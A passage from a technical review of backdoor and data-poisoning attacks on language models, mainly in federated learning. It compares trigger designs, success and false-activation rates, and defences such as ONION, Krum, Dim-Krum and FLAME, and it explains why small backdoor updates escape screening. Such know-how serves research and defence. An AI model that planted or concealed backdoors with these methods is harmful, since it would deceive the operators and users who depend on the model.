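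A spelling checker would catch a misspelling such as "tabel", so Sun recommends changes that produce another real word, such as a plural. The resulting sentence may still be odd. In one of Sun's examples, a film's "hero" becomes "her". A plural that fits the sentence is harder to notice, but such plurals are also common in ordinary writing, and Sun doesn't measure how often triggers of this kind activate the backdoor by accident.

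A rare word such as "cf" is probably the easiest text trigger to learn, because the model only has to connect one row of its embedding table with the target. It is also the closest text equivalent of the single image patch that dominates attention. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) reports that in backdoored language transformers, attention shifts from other tokens to the trigger. Removing the parts of the attention layers where this happened improved accuracy on triggered texts.

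A rare word is also easy to detect. A defence called ONION scores each word by how much the text's perplexity falls when that word is removed, and flags words with unusually high scores. In Wei and colleagues' tests, it flagged 78.5% to 83% of texts containing "cf", compared with 1.5% to 3% of clean texts. The models Wei and colleagues fine-tuned also produced the target output for 1% to 6.5% of ordinary customer-support tickets. Customers should rarely write "cf" by accident, so it seems more likely that the models learned the trigger imprecisely than that these tickets contained it.

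A common word such as "honestly" doesn't stand out as a trigger, but it also appears in correctly labelled reviews, so the model learns that the word doesn't determine the label. An attacker can make the trigger rarer by replacing a word with an uncommon synonym, which keeps the sentence grammatical but may slightly change its meaning.

### A whole sentence

A fixed sentence gives the model several tokens to recognise, though it might learn to rely on only one or two of them. The main advantage for the attacker is that removing any single word leaves the rest of the sentence in place, which makes it hard for ONION to detect. ONION flagged only 8% to 10% of Wei and colleagues' texts that contained "I watched this 3D movie". A person would notice that sentence at once in an unrelated text, such as a complaint about soup. Sentence triggers also raised the perplexity of the whole text, and Wei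 and colleagues expect a simple perplexity filter to remove most of them.

Sun's triggers are exclamations such as "wow!" and "oh my god!", which fit more naturally into reviews and reached 100% success on SST-2. Sun chose exclamations that rarely appeared in the training data, but people do write them, and the tests don't show what happens when an honest reviewer uses one.

False activation was a problem even for the sentence about the 3D film, which customers are unlikely to put in support tickets. Wei and colleagues measured rates of 0%, 2%, 17.5% and 36.5% across four models, with the highest in LLaMA-3.1. In an earlier test on general instructions, the same model's rate rose from 1.5% to 19.5% when they trained it harder to produce the target text. The strength of the training therefore seems to matter more here than the rarity of the sentence.

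### Sentence structure

*Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced a trigger that is a template, the outermost structure of a sentence, rather than a fixed word or phrase added to the text. "I like apples." has the template noun phrase, verb phrase, full stop. The trigger template starts with a subordinate clause, followed by a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase, as in "When the soup reached our table, it was cold."

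To build the poisoned data, Qi and colleagues used a paraphrasing model that could write in 20 common templates. They counted how often each template appeared in the training data and chose the rarest. A rare template separates poisoned examples from clean ones, which helps the model under attack associate the template with the target label. A template outside the 20 might have been rarer still, but the paraphrasing model would have written poor paraphrases with it. Qi and colleagues discarded paraphrases that repeated words or had very high perplexity.

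These are their attack success rates on SST-2:

| Trigger | LSTM | BERT | BERT after further training on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 94.05% | 100% | 99.89% |
| Fixed sentence | 98.79% | 100% | 99.67% |
| Syntax | 93.08% | 98.18% | 91.53% |

On a dataset of offensive posts, the syntax trigger came within 1.5 points of the other two in every column. Clean accuracy for BERT on SST-2 fell from 92.20% to 90.93%. But the attack used a lot of poisoned data, 20% of the training examples in the first two columns and 30% in the third. Qi and colleagues don't report how often an unpoisoned model assigns the target label to the paraphrases. Some paraphrases may change the sentiment, so part of the attack's success may not come from the backdoor.

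The words differ each time this trigger is used, so the model can't learn it from one row of the embedding table and has to recognise how the words fit together. It may already have learned much of this in pretraining, because *SynGhost* (2024) found that pretrained language models represent sentence structure in detail in their middle layers. If so, the attacker only has to link an existing feature to a label.

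One such sentence would look normal to a reader, but someone inspecting the training data might wonder why so many negative reviews with this structure had positive labels. Against one defence, Qi and colleagues' attack kept a success rate above 90%, while attacks with inserted triggers dropped to about 50%. Later defences look for structure directly. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) replaces a sentence's meaningful words and checks whether the label stays the same, as it would if the label depended on structure alone. The best detector in the paper's tests usually found more than 90% of the poisoned texts.

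Accidental firing should be a serious weakness, because sentences that open with "when" or "if" are ordinary English. Qi and colleagues don't measure it separately, but the small drop in clean accuracy suggests that it was uncommon in their data. However, they had picked the template that was rarest in that data, and accidental firing might be much more common on a client's phone.

Most of the evidence on syntax triggers also comes from this one template. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) and *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) still test their defences on it. Results for "syntax triggers" may therefore be weak evidence about other structures.

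### Style

A style trigger changes how a text is written and is meant to preserve its content. An earlier attack, StyleBkd, used a style-transfer model to make text sound like the Bible or a poem. BadStyle uses a large language model instead and adds less conspicuous styles, such as informal and legal language. Wei and colleagues consider an attacker who publishes a backdoored model, so no other client's update dilutes the backdoor. A company then uses the model to answer support tickets, and when a ticket is in the chosen style, the model adds a line advertising a website to an otherwise normal reply.

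Wei and colleagues fine-tuned four open models using LoRA. They first trained in the usual way on clean and poisoned examples, then added an objective that rewards the advertising line on triggered inputs and penalises it on clean ones. The first two columns below show their results averaged over the four models.

| Trigger | ASR, usual training | ASR, added objective | False activation on support tickets | Triggered texts flagged by ONION |
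|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 96% | 97% | 1–6.5% | 78.5–83% |
| Fixed sentence | 82% | 96% | 0–36.5% | 8–10% |
| Biblical | 76% | 95% | 1–2.5% | 0% |
| Poetic | 69% | 90% | 3–17% | 0–6.5% |
| Shakespearean | 61% | 95% | 0.5–3.5% | 0.5–6.5% |
| Step by step | 58% | 95% | 2.5–36.5% | 0–1% |
| Informal | 50% | 83% | 2–9.5% | 1.5–11% |
| Legal | 49% | 86% | 11–73.5% | 0–0.5% |

Some triggers almost always failed, which the averages don't show. With the usual training, the rare word worked 98.5% of the time on LLaMA-3.1, but the legal and step-by-step styles worked only 2% and 1.5% of the time.

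A style has no fixed form, so the model has to learn what many differently worded examples have in common. That is easier if the style has its own vocabulary. Biblical English has "unto" and "ere", and a model may learn just those words. Legal and informal writing overlap more with ordinary prose, which could explain both their lower success and the legal style's false activations. Support tickets are often rather formal, and on LLaMA-3.1 the legal style's false-activation rate was 73.5% for tickets, compared with 13% for general instructions.

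Whether a trigger is stealthy therefore depends on who or what checks the text. ONION missed every biblical text, but a support agent would almost certainly notice a complaint written in King James English. The same agent would have no reason to suspect an informal complaint.

A subtle trigger also does not hide the model's response to it. Wei and colleagues tested BAIT, a defence that examines the model instead of its inputs and looks for a reply that the model is unusually likely to produce. BAIT recovered the hidden advertising line in 82.5% to 97.5% of the models with style backdoors and in 80% of those with rare-word backdoors. After the attacker disguised the training data, BAIT's detection rate across all triggers fell from 91% to 32%.

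### Several words at once

An attacker can reduce accidental firing without using unusual words by making the trigger several common words scattered through the text. If each of two words appears in 1% of prompts and they occur independently, both appear in one prompt in 10,000. In the soup review example, the trigger might require "honestly" in the review and "briefly" in the instruction that comes with it.

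The model then has to learn that neither word alone should activate the backdoor. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained for this with counterexamples that contain only part of the trigger and keep the correct answer. For a trigger of $n$ words, each with its own place in the prompt, there are $2^n - 2$ incomplete versions, so a two-word trigger has two. But the backdoor still activated when both words appeared in the same part of the prompt, an arrangement absent from the training data, so Huang and colleagues had to add counterexamples with the words in the wrong places.

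They then tested LLaMA-7B on a dataset of messages labelled by emotion. With 3% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded every time, and incomplete triggers set it off in at most 2.06% of cases. With 1% poisoned, the attack succeeded only 28.1% of the time, and incomplete triggers set it off in as many as 16.73% of cases. For the larger LLaMA-30B, also with 1% poisoned, that last figure reached 39.38%.

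Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models need more poisoned data, but the results do not consistently fit that pattern. At 1% poisoning, both larger models had higher attack success rates than the smallest. On LLaMA-30B, the success rate was 96.53% at 3% poisoning, 50.27% at 5% and 100% at 10%.

ONION detected none of the trigger words in the instructions and 12.1% of those in the inputs. Huang and colleagues attribute this low detection rate to a very low change in perplexity, but they measured average increases of between 54 and 795, depending on the dataset and the part of the prompt. Splitting the trigger does help, since putting both words in one part usually raised that part's perplexity at least twice as much.

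Huang and colleagues also built a trigger from a word in the question and a red patch in the middle of an image, so the two kinds of trigger can be compared within one model. The patch alone almost never set off the backdoor, while the word alone did so in more than 60% of cases in some tests. They suspect that a meaningful word gives the model a stronger signal than a meaningless red square. They tested language models with an added image input, so the result may not hold for a ViT, where a patch is the only kind of trigger.

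Abstract features can also be combined. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) pairs the Hidden Killer template with the subjunctive mood ("If the soup had come sooner, it would have been hot"), aiming to make the attack both more successful and stealthier.

### Do subtler triggers work less well?

Li and colleagues say that triggers made by paraphrasing gain stealth at the expense of effectiveness. Qi and colleagues say that their syntax trigger is about as effective as an inserted word. Much of the disagreement comes from the amount of poisoned data. SST-2 has 6,920 training sentences. Qi and colleagues poisoned 20% of them, nearly 1,400 sentences, whereas Li and colleagues poisoned 0.3%, about 21 sentences, for these results:

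| Trigger | Attack success rate | Perplexity (clean text: 296) |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 52.8% | 847 |
| Optimised common word, inserted at random | 95.6% | 864 |
| Optimised common word, with ChatGPT rewriting the sentence around it | 93.5% | 95 |
| Named style, older style-transfer model | 27.3% | 153 |
| Named style, written by ChatGPT | 85.1% | 67 |
| ChatGPT's own way of writing | 25.5% | 72 |

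With so few poisoned examples, two of the three style triggers do badly, which supports Li and colleagues. But the third beats the rare word by more than 30 points, and its text is much more fluent. Rewriting the sentence around the optimised word loses only two points. Success seems to depend less on how visible the trigger is than on how consistently it marks the poisoned examples and whether it already pushes the model towards the target. The attacks aren't fully comparable, because some also select which sentences to poison.

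BadStyle's results suggest the same thing for text generation. With the usual training, every style trigger was less reliable than the rare word, but the added objective brought the biblical, Shakespearean and step-by-step styles to within about two points of it. Subtle triggers can work nearly as well as obvious ones, but they often need more poisoned examples or a stronger training signal.

In a federation, a malicious client controls both. If it is one of ten equal clients and poisons 20% of its data, the rate Qi and colleagues used, 2% of all the training data is poisoned. That is between 20%, where the syntax trigger worked about as well as a word, and 0.3%, where the older style trigger mostly failed. But these results come from centralised training, and averaging separately trained models is not the same as training on pooled data, so they can't predict how well each trigger type will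 work after aggregation.

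## Are text backdoors harder to insert than image backdoors, or harder to detect?

An attacker has more trouble finding a good trigger in text than in images, because words cannot be changed in small steps. But Zhang, Su and Sun (2022) concluded in *Dim-Krum* that text backdoors are harder to defend against than image backdoors. They tested FedAvg and seven aggregation rules designed to resist malicious clients, and text backdoors still succeeded more than 80% of the time under five of the seven.

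These two views concern different stages of the attack. An attacker can pick a trigger such as "cf" without any search, so the difficulty of designing triggers need not slow them down. The backdoor then has to survive averaging with honest updates and get past any screening by the server. A trigger can do well at one of these and badly at the other.

### Four triggers and one malicious client

Zhang and colleagues trained TextCNN, a small convolutional network for classifying text, for 30 rounds across ten clients, one of them malicious. All the clients had data with the same distribution. Of the four datasets, SST-2 and IMDb contain film reviews labeled positive or negative, Amazon contains product reviews labeled the same way, and AG News contains news sorted into four topics. Each experiment was run ten times, with a different client as the attacker each time.

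Two of the four attacks used rare words such as "cf". One trained on poisoned text in the usual way, while the other changed only the trigger word's row in the embedding table. The third attack used the sentence "I watched this 3d movie", and the fourth used the syntactic template from *Hidden Killer*. These are the attack success rates, averaged over the four datasets:

| Trigger | FedAvg | Coordinate-wise median | Krum | Dim-Krum |
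|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word, embedding only | 99.40% | 80.73% | 11.49% | 13.22% |
| Rare word, usual training | 99.17% | 87.78% | 64.20% | 15.29% |
| Fixed sentence | 100% | 99.85% | 97.45% | 22.16% |
| Syntax | 78.83% | 60.10% | 41.64% | 22.90% |
| Average | 94.35% | 82.12% | 53.69% | 18.39% |

Dim-Krum is Zhang and colleagues' own defence. FedAvg does no screening, so its column shows how easy the backdoors are to insert. Three of the four worked almost every time, apparently without the attacker scaling up its updates. The malicious client took part in every round, so it could keep restoring whatever averaging removed. An unscaled attack does poorly if the attacker takes part only once.

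The syntax trigger was harder to insert. It also lowered clean accuracy under FedAvg from 87.58% without an attack to 83.77%. The other three triggers left clean accuracy unchanged.

The Krum column measures detection: Krum nearly always stopped the embedding-only attack and almost never stopped the fixed-sentence attack. This may be because the embedding-only attack changes only one row of 300 numbers, whereas a sentence of common words can spread the change over much more of the network. Zhang and colleagues don't test this explanation.

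The lowest rates in the table may not indicate a working backdoor. On a two-label task, a classifier with 85% accuracy and no backdoor would have a rate of about 15% from its ordinary mistakes. Zhang and colleagues don't report the rate for an unattacked model, so it's hard to say how much of the 18% remaining under Dim-Krum comes from the attack.

### Why a small change is hard to spot

To explain these failures, Zhang and colleagues compare the change that a backdoor makes to a parameter with the amount by which honest clients already disagree about it. Suppose honest updates to one parameter average $\mu$ and have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the backdoor shifts the malicious client's update by $\Delta$. The relative backdoor strength is

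$$\frac{|\Delta|}{\sigma}$$

Now take one honest client and one malicious client. If both updates follow a normal distribution with the same spread, they are

$$x_{\text{honest}} = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon_1, \qquad x_{\text{malicious}} = \mu + \Delta + \sigma\varepsilon_2$$

where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are independent standard normal variables. A server that suspects whichever client lies further from $\mu$ makes a mistake when

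$$\left|\frac{\Delta}{\sigma} + \varepsilon_2\right| < |\varepsilon_1|$$

Squaring both sides and factoring the difference gives

$$\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma} + \varepsilon_2 + \varepsilon_1\right)\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma} + \varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1\right) < 0$$

so the server is wrong when exactly one of the two factors is negative. The sum and the difference of $\varepsilon_2$ and $\varepsilon_1$ are themselves independent normal variables, each with a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$. Each factor is therefore positive with probability $\Phi(\Delta/\sqrt2\sigma)$ and negative with probability $\Phi(-\Delta/\sqrt2\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. There are two ways for one factor to be negative and the other positive, which gives

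$$P_{\text{error}} = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)$$

| Relative strength | Chance of suspecting the wrong client |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 46% |
| 1 | 36% |
| 3 | 3% |

At a strength of 0.5, the server does little better than toss a coin.

A real server compares all the parameters at once, so chance variation in the parameters the backdoor doesn't change can hide the changes it makes. Suppose a model has a million parameters and the backdoor shifts 1,000 of them by one standard deviation each. If the server sums the squared distances over all the parameters, the backdoor raises the malicious client's total by about $1{,}000\sigma^2$. But the difference between two clients' totals has a standard deviation of about $2{,}000\sigma^2$ from chance alone, so the server would flag the wrong client roughly 31% of the time.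 If it could sum over only the 1,000 shifted parameters, that standard deviation would fall to about $90\sigma^2$ and the server would almost never flag the wrong client.

Zhang and colleagues make the same point with an upper bound on the error. Suppose the server compares $m$ parameters, honest updates vary equally on all of them, and $R$ is the sum of the squared relative strengths. Their bound then simplifies to

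$$P_{\text{error}} < \frac{4(m+R)}{R^2}$$

In the example, the bound is about 4 for the whole model, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. For the 1,000 shifted parameters, the bound is 0.008.

### Comparing a thousandth of the parameters

The server doesn't know which parameters the attacker changed. Dim-Krum gets around this by looking wherever two clients differ most:

1. For every pair of clients, the server finds the 0.1% of parameters on which their updates differ most, and uses the average difference there as the distance between them.
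2. It gives each client a score by adding up the distances to its nearest neighbours. It also adds nine tenths of the client's score from the previous round, so that suspicion builds up over time.
3. It averages the update of the client with the lowest score and those of that client's five nearest neighbours, and discards the other four.
4. It adds random noise to the average, in proportion to how much the chosen updates vary.

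Against the fixed sentence, the share of parameters made a large difference:

| Share of parameters compared | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 19.82% |
| 0.01% | 18.72% |
| 0.1% | 22.16% |
| 1% | 48.07% |
| 10% | 89.10% |
| 100% | 99.91% |

This is good evidence that concentrating on a few parameters helps, as the calculation predicts, but that isn't enough on its own. The attack's success rate rose from 22.16% to 64.17% without the noise, and to 52.86% without the memory of earlier rounds. The noise also causes most of the drop in clean accuracy, from 87.64% under FedAvg to 84.62% under Dim-Krum. Without noise, Dim-Krum's clean accuracy was 86.76%.

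Dim-Krum did much worse when clients' data differed. The following rates are averages over all four triggers and all four datasets:

| Setting | FedAvg | Krum | Dim-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IID, one malicious client | 94.35% | 53.69% | 18.39% |
| Non-IID, one malicious client | 92.00% | 69.61% | 57.25% |
| IID, two malicious clients | 97.13% | 74.43% | 24.37% |
| IID, three malicious clients | 98.60% | 87.57% | 35.74% |
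| IID, four malicious clients | 99.07% | 96.28% | 53.68% |

The non-IID result fits the theory. When honest clients disagree more, $\sigma$ rises and the relative strength of the same backdoor falls. Dim-Krum's clean accuracy also dropped to 78.29%, seven points below FedAvg's. *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023), a survey, objects that defences of this kind usually assume IID clients, which real federations seldom have. Jiang and colleagues describe another defence, Fed-FA, which estimates how far clients' data differ and excludes suspicious clients, but it requires a lot of computation.

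Even in the IID case, attack success rates under Dim-Krum varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 10 to 20 points, because the attack mostly fails when the defence identifies the malicious client and mostly works when it doesn't. An operator who runs one federation will therefore see one of these outcomes rather than the average.

Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers that adapted by keeping their update close to an honest one or by leaving the trigger word's embedding unchanged. The attack success rate stayed between 13% and 18%, about the same as without these changes. They suggest that the noise overwhelms a backdoor small enough to escape detection. But they tested this only with rare-word triggers, and the fixed-sentence trigger had been much harder for Krum to stop.

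### Where the image figures come from

The evidence so far shows that some text backdoors are hard to detect. To show that they are harder to detect than image backdoors, Zhang and colleagues take the image attack success rates from *Robust Federated Learning with Attack-Adaptive Aggregation* (Wan and Chen, 2021). Wan and Chen trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten clients. With FedAvg and one malicious client, the backdoor worked 57.37% of the time, well below the 94.35% average for text.

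Wan and Chen's use of non-IID data explains little of the gap, because the text backdoors still averaged 92.00% when Zhang and colleagues split their data by the same method. Among many other differences, the image model had ten classes and a trigger of twelve red pixels, while the text models had two or four classes and far fewer layers. With four malicious clients, the image backdoor reached 91.02%, so image backdoors are not hard to insert in general.

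A comparison using the same defence gives Zhang and colleagues stronger support. Wan and Chen's defence trains a small neural network on simulated attacks to recognise malicious updates. On CIFAR-10, with one malicious client, it cut attack success to 6.78%. When Zhang and colleagues trained and tested it on the fixed-sentence attack, the attack succeeded 98.05% of the time. The difference is striking because the defence was trained for the attack it faced in both cases, but it might still come from the network, the dataset or the way Zhang and colleagues set up a rival's method.

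Wan and Chen's only text experiment did not include a backdoor, although Zhang and colleagues also write that Wan and Chen's experiments support the same conclusion about text. The malicious clients either swapped positive and negative labels or reversed their updates, and both attacks aim to ruin the model's ordinary performance. Most defences did badly, some worse than FedAvg, which suggests that screening text updates is difficult, but the experiment did not test triggers.

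Zhang and colleagues measured relative backdoor strength in both image and text models themselves. With all parameters included, the malicious image client was far from the others. The malicious text client was, on average, closer to its neighbours than the median client was, so a server using Krum would have ranked it as more trustworthy than most honest clients.

The image model in that comparison was LeNet, a very small convolutional network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Its results average three attacks, one of which only swaps labels and has no trigger. Label swapping probably stands out more than an attack that adds a hidden behaviour, because its updates contradict what honest clients teach the model about ordinary digits. MNIST is also a poor stand-in for images generally. In Wan and Chen's experiments, the backdoor faded as training went on with MNIST, but not with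 CIFAR-10 or Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. They attribute this difference to ResNet-18's larger capacity.

Zhang and colleagues say the normal distribution is only an illustration, and it cannot fully explain their measurement. In their model, the backdoor adds a shift to an otherwise typical update, which on average can only move the malicious client further from the rest. If the real client ended up closer than the median, its update must also have varied less than honest updates do, a difference the model does not include.

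The difficulty may also come from the model's architecture more than from language. TextCNN's embedding table holds 300 numbers for each of 25,000 words, or 7.5 million parameters, about nine tenths of the network. LeNet has no such table. A backdoor that changes few of the table's rows will look weak when the server averages over all of them. If this is the reason, the difficulty should depend on which parts of the model clients send, and it could be quite different when they send only LoRA adapters.

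All of these models are also older than the systems people now want to train, and none of those Zhang and colleagues tested was a transformer. When they repeated their tests on two recurrent networks, the fixed-sentence attack succeeded more than 99% of the time under Krum, and 13% and 25% of the time under Dim-Krum.

### The same defences on BERT and GPT-2

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *How Robust Are Language Models against Backdoors in Federated Learning?*, tested several defences on federated transformers. Ten of the 100 clients took part in each round, and malicious clients were active from round 10 to round 30. Some of the defences keep every update but weaken it by clipping its norm or adding noise to the result. The others, Multi-Krum and FLAME, screen updates first. Multi-Krum averages several of the updates that lie closest to their neighbours, whereas Krum keeps only one.

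On BERT, trained to classify film reviews from SST-2, screening worked well against rare-word triggers. Multi-Krum and FLAME kept the success rates of two such attacks below 10%. With noise alone, both attacks reached 100% almost immediately. Clipping did somewhat better against the simpler attack, which reached 50% soon after it began. The other attack, RIPPLe, trains the backdoor in a way that limits its conflict with the main task, and it exceeded 90% under clipping.

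These results differ from those of Zhang and colleagues, whose rare-word attack with ordinary training succeeded 64.20% of the time under Krum. Krum's weakness against rare words in TextCNN did not carry over to BERT in this experiment, but the federations differ in so many ways that the architecture may not be the reason.

A third attack on BERT used paraphrases from a large language model as its trigger. Its success rate averaged 61% under clipping and noise, and stayed below 50% under screening. Kim and colleagues treat 50% as the threshold for success because random guessing between two labels would score that much. But a trained classifier that is right about nine times in ten should assign the target label to only about a tenth of reviews from the other class, unless the paraphrases have changed their meaning. A rate of 40% could therefore still indicate a backdoor, so a result below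 50% doesn't show that screening removed it.

GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters, gave a clearer test of the trigger's effect. Kim and colleagues trained it to predict the next token in Shakespeare's works and attacked it with Neurotoxin, a method that puts the backdoor into parameters that honest clients rarely change. They ran Neurotoxin once with rare tokens and once with sentences containing profanity and hate speech. With 10% of clients malicious, the results were:

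| Neurotoxin trigger | Norm clipping | Multi-Krum | FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens | 94% within 12 rounds | 0% | 0% |
| Sentences | 68.4% within 10 rounds | about 70% within 10 rounds | about 70% within 10 rounds |

The sentence trigger was harder to insert fully and much harder to detect. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between its updates and honest clients' updates, as relative backdoor strength would predict, but they report no measurements of the updates. The output paired with the sentence trigger may also be easier or harder to learn, so the trigger's wording may not be the only cause.

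This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' result for fixed sentences, but Kim and colleagues didn't try a sentence trigger on BERT or test Dim-Krum on either model. They had no image model, so their experiments don't directly show whether text is harder to defend than images.

Screening also slowed aggregation. For GPT-2 Medium, one aggregation took 3.9 seconds with the simpler defences, 27.03 seconds with Multi-Krum and 63.20 seconds with FLAME. Kim and colleagues expect the computation required to grow exponentially for models with billions of parameters. That looks too pessimistic for Multi-Krum, since the work of comparing every pair of updates grows linearly with the number of parameters. But it also grows with the square of the number of clients, which could matter in a large federation.

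### One attack on both images and text

*Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) runs the same attack on images and text, so the two can be compared without taking either result from another paper. The attack tries to separate the backdoor from the main task, so that honest clients weaken the backdoor less when they train on their own data.

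On images, the attacker follows the gradient to find a pattern that makes the model's output as different as possible from its output on the clean image. On text, the trigger words are fixed rare words, and the attacker chooses only where to put them, replacing the words whose removal changes the model's output most. The method is therefore much less flexible on text, as expected given how hard it is to search among tokens.

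The text backdoor wasn't hard to insert. In a federation of 200 clients, with one malicious client taking part every ten rounds, the attack reached a success rate of nearly 100% on Yelp reviews after only a few malicious updates. In the image experiments with non-IID data, it reached 95.71% on CIFAR-10 and 90.87% on Tiny-ImageNet. However, the Yelp experiment used IID data, and its malicious client poisoned a quarter of its examples, compared with about 8% for CIFAR-10. The text model was also a pretrained transformer, while the image model was ResNet-18.

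The text result may also overstate the backdoor's effect. Replacing "cold", the most important word in the soup review, removes the complaint, so even a model without a backdoor might classify the review as positive. Wang and colleagues don't report how often a model without a backdoor gives the target label to reviews altered in this way.

Wang and colleagues tested defences only on CIFAR-10. With a quarter of the clients malicious, their attack succeeded at least 99.75% of the time under each of six defences, including Krum, Multi-Krum and FLAME. This is a problem for the claim that image backdoors are easy to defend against. An ordinary fixed patch succeeded only 9.43% of the time even with no defence, so one can make image backdoors look weak or nearly unstoppable by choosing a different attack. (The fixed patch's failure is surprising, given that a fixed pattern reached 91.02% in Wan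 and Chen's experiment with four malicious clients out of ten.)

Li, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Foundation Models in Federated Learning*, also compared images and text, but in their attack all the clients are honest and the backdoor comes from synthetic training data. The server generates this data with a large pretrained model, GPT-4 for news articles and DALL-E for pictures. It uses the data to prepare the shared model and, after each round, to transfer what the clients' models have learned. The attacker tampers with the server's request to the pretrained model so that some of the synthetic examples carry a trigger and the target label.

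The trigger was a pixel pattern for images and a fixed sentence for text. With ten clients, or five for CIFAR-100, all taking part in every round and holding IID data, the attack success rates were:

| Dataset and model | No defence | Limit on update norm | Krum | Limit on norm plus noise | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.83% | 72.42% | 93.36% | 80.24% | 84.79% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 87.31% | 70.13% | 87.09% | 67.18% | 77.84% |
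| AG News, DistilBERT | 76.07% | 71.34% | 75.21% | 40.25% | 37.81% |

DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT. Pruning uses the clients' clean data to find and remove neurons that appear to serve the backdoor. Without a defense, the attack reached 92% to 94% on CIFAR-10, 83% to 88% on CIFAR-100 and 71% to 79% on AG News. These ranges cover IID and non-IID data, and clients with the same or different architectures.

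The text backdoor was weaker than the image backdoor here, and noise and pruning reduced it more, although noise also lowered clean accuracy by 11 to 16 points. Pruning was less effective on text with non-IID data, where 65.66% of attacks still succeeded. The comparison is limited because the image and text models differ in architecture and pretraining, their synthetic data came from different generators, and the server trained ResNet-18 on these data for three times as many passes as DistilBERT.

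Li and colleagues' result doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues' claim about detection, because there was no malicious update for Krum to detect. It does count against the broader idea that a backdoor is harder to remove simply because it is in text. Li and colleagues also tested a conventional attack with a malicious client. On images, it did much worse than their own attack, but they report no text results for it.

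Neither study that covers both kinds of data confirms a general difference in detectability. Wang and colleagues tested no defences on text, and in Li and colleagues' study the clients' updates contained nothing malicious for the defences to detect. The 2022 finding better supports the narrower claim that sentence triggers get past Krum-style screening more often than rare words do. That held in TextCNN, both recurrent networks and GPT-2. The gap was about 70 points in GPT-2 but less than three in one of the recurrent networks, where rare words with ordinary training also succeeded 97.01% of the time. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for both images and text, also uses sentence triggers, so it could test this more widely.

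## What changes when the model writes text instead of choosing a label?

Most of the text attacks described so far make a classifier choose the wrong label. When the model writes text instead, the attacker has a wider choice of targets, from a single word to a change of tone. The choice of target affects how hard the backdoor is to insert and what an attack success rate measures.

### From two labels to any text

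| Task | Possible outputs | A possible target |
|---|---|---|
| Label a review's sentiment | 2 | "positive" |
| Predict the next word | 50,000 | "delicious" |
| Answer a question in 20 words | about $10^{94}$ | an answer that also recommends a certain clinic |
| Respond to an instruction in 100 words | about $10^{470}$ | a reply in a hostile tone |

The last two counts include every sequence of words from a 50,000-word vocabulary, and nearly all are nonsense. How hard a backdoor is to learn depends less on the number of possible outputs than on whether the desired output depends on the prompt. A backdoor that always produces the same 100-word advertisement has only one output to learn, just like one that always produces "positive". In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) call a fixed change, such as a particular label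 or an inserted word, a "concrete task". They call a property that the output must have, such as containing an insult, a "meta-task".

Even a fixed passage demands more than a label, because the model has to get every word right. The probability that it writes a passage $y$ of $T$ words in response to a prompt $x$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A backdoor that averaging has weakened could still flip labels but fail to reproduce a long passage word for word. A sentiment classifier makes a single decision, and the target label wins once its probability passes 50%. But if the backdoor gives each word of a target passage a probability of 99%, and the model samples words according to their probabilities, it produces a 20-word passage intact 82% of the time and a 100-word passage 37% of the time. In practice, the later words of a memorised passage are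 probably easier to reproduce than the opening, since each follows from the words before it.

A reply that fits the prompt can't be memorised in this way, because each poisoned example contains a different reply. The model has to learn what those replies share while still answering the question. But a pretrained model can already write rudely or recommend a clinic, so the backdoor only has to switch that behaviour on.

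Experiments outside federated learning suggest that backdoors are harder to insert when the target output depends on the prompt, though the comparisons are confounded. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B with three kinds of trigger: a random string, a style and a sentence structure. Attacks that made the model open every reply with the same insult succeeded 96% to 100% of the time. Attacks that made it comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse succeeded 55% to 87% of the time. But poisoned examples made up half the training data for the insult and at most 1% for the harmful requests. The model's safety training also worked against compliance, so the need to write a different reply each time may explain only part of the gap.

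*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) compares two ways to ruin a model's answers. The model's scores on triggered inputs fell by 39.3 points on average when the poisoned examples repeated the trigger phrase as the answer, and by 20.0 points when the poisoned answers were random. A simple rule was apparently easier to learn than unrelated outputs. Most triggered inputs produced short, incoherent text, which a user would notice immediately. Writing a fluent reply that also serves the attacker is harder, which may be why BadStyle needed an extra training signal to make its advertising line appear reliably.

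### One word at the end of a sentence

Predicting the next word takes only one decision, though the vocabulary is large. The 2018 experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a two-layer LSTM with 10 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Its clients were 83,293 Reddit users, each with 150 to 500 posts from November 2017. In each round, 100 of them trained the model to predict the next word from a vocabulary of the 50,000 most frequent words in the data.

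An honest client trains on sequences of 64 words and computes the loss at every word:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{honest}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{64} \ln p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

The attacker took ordinary sequences, replaced the end of each with the trigger sentence and the chosen last word $\tau$, and computed the loss only there:

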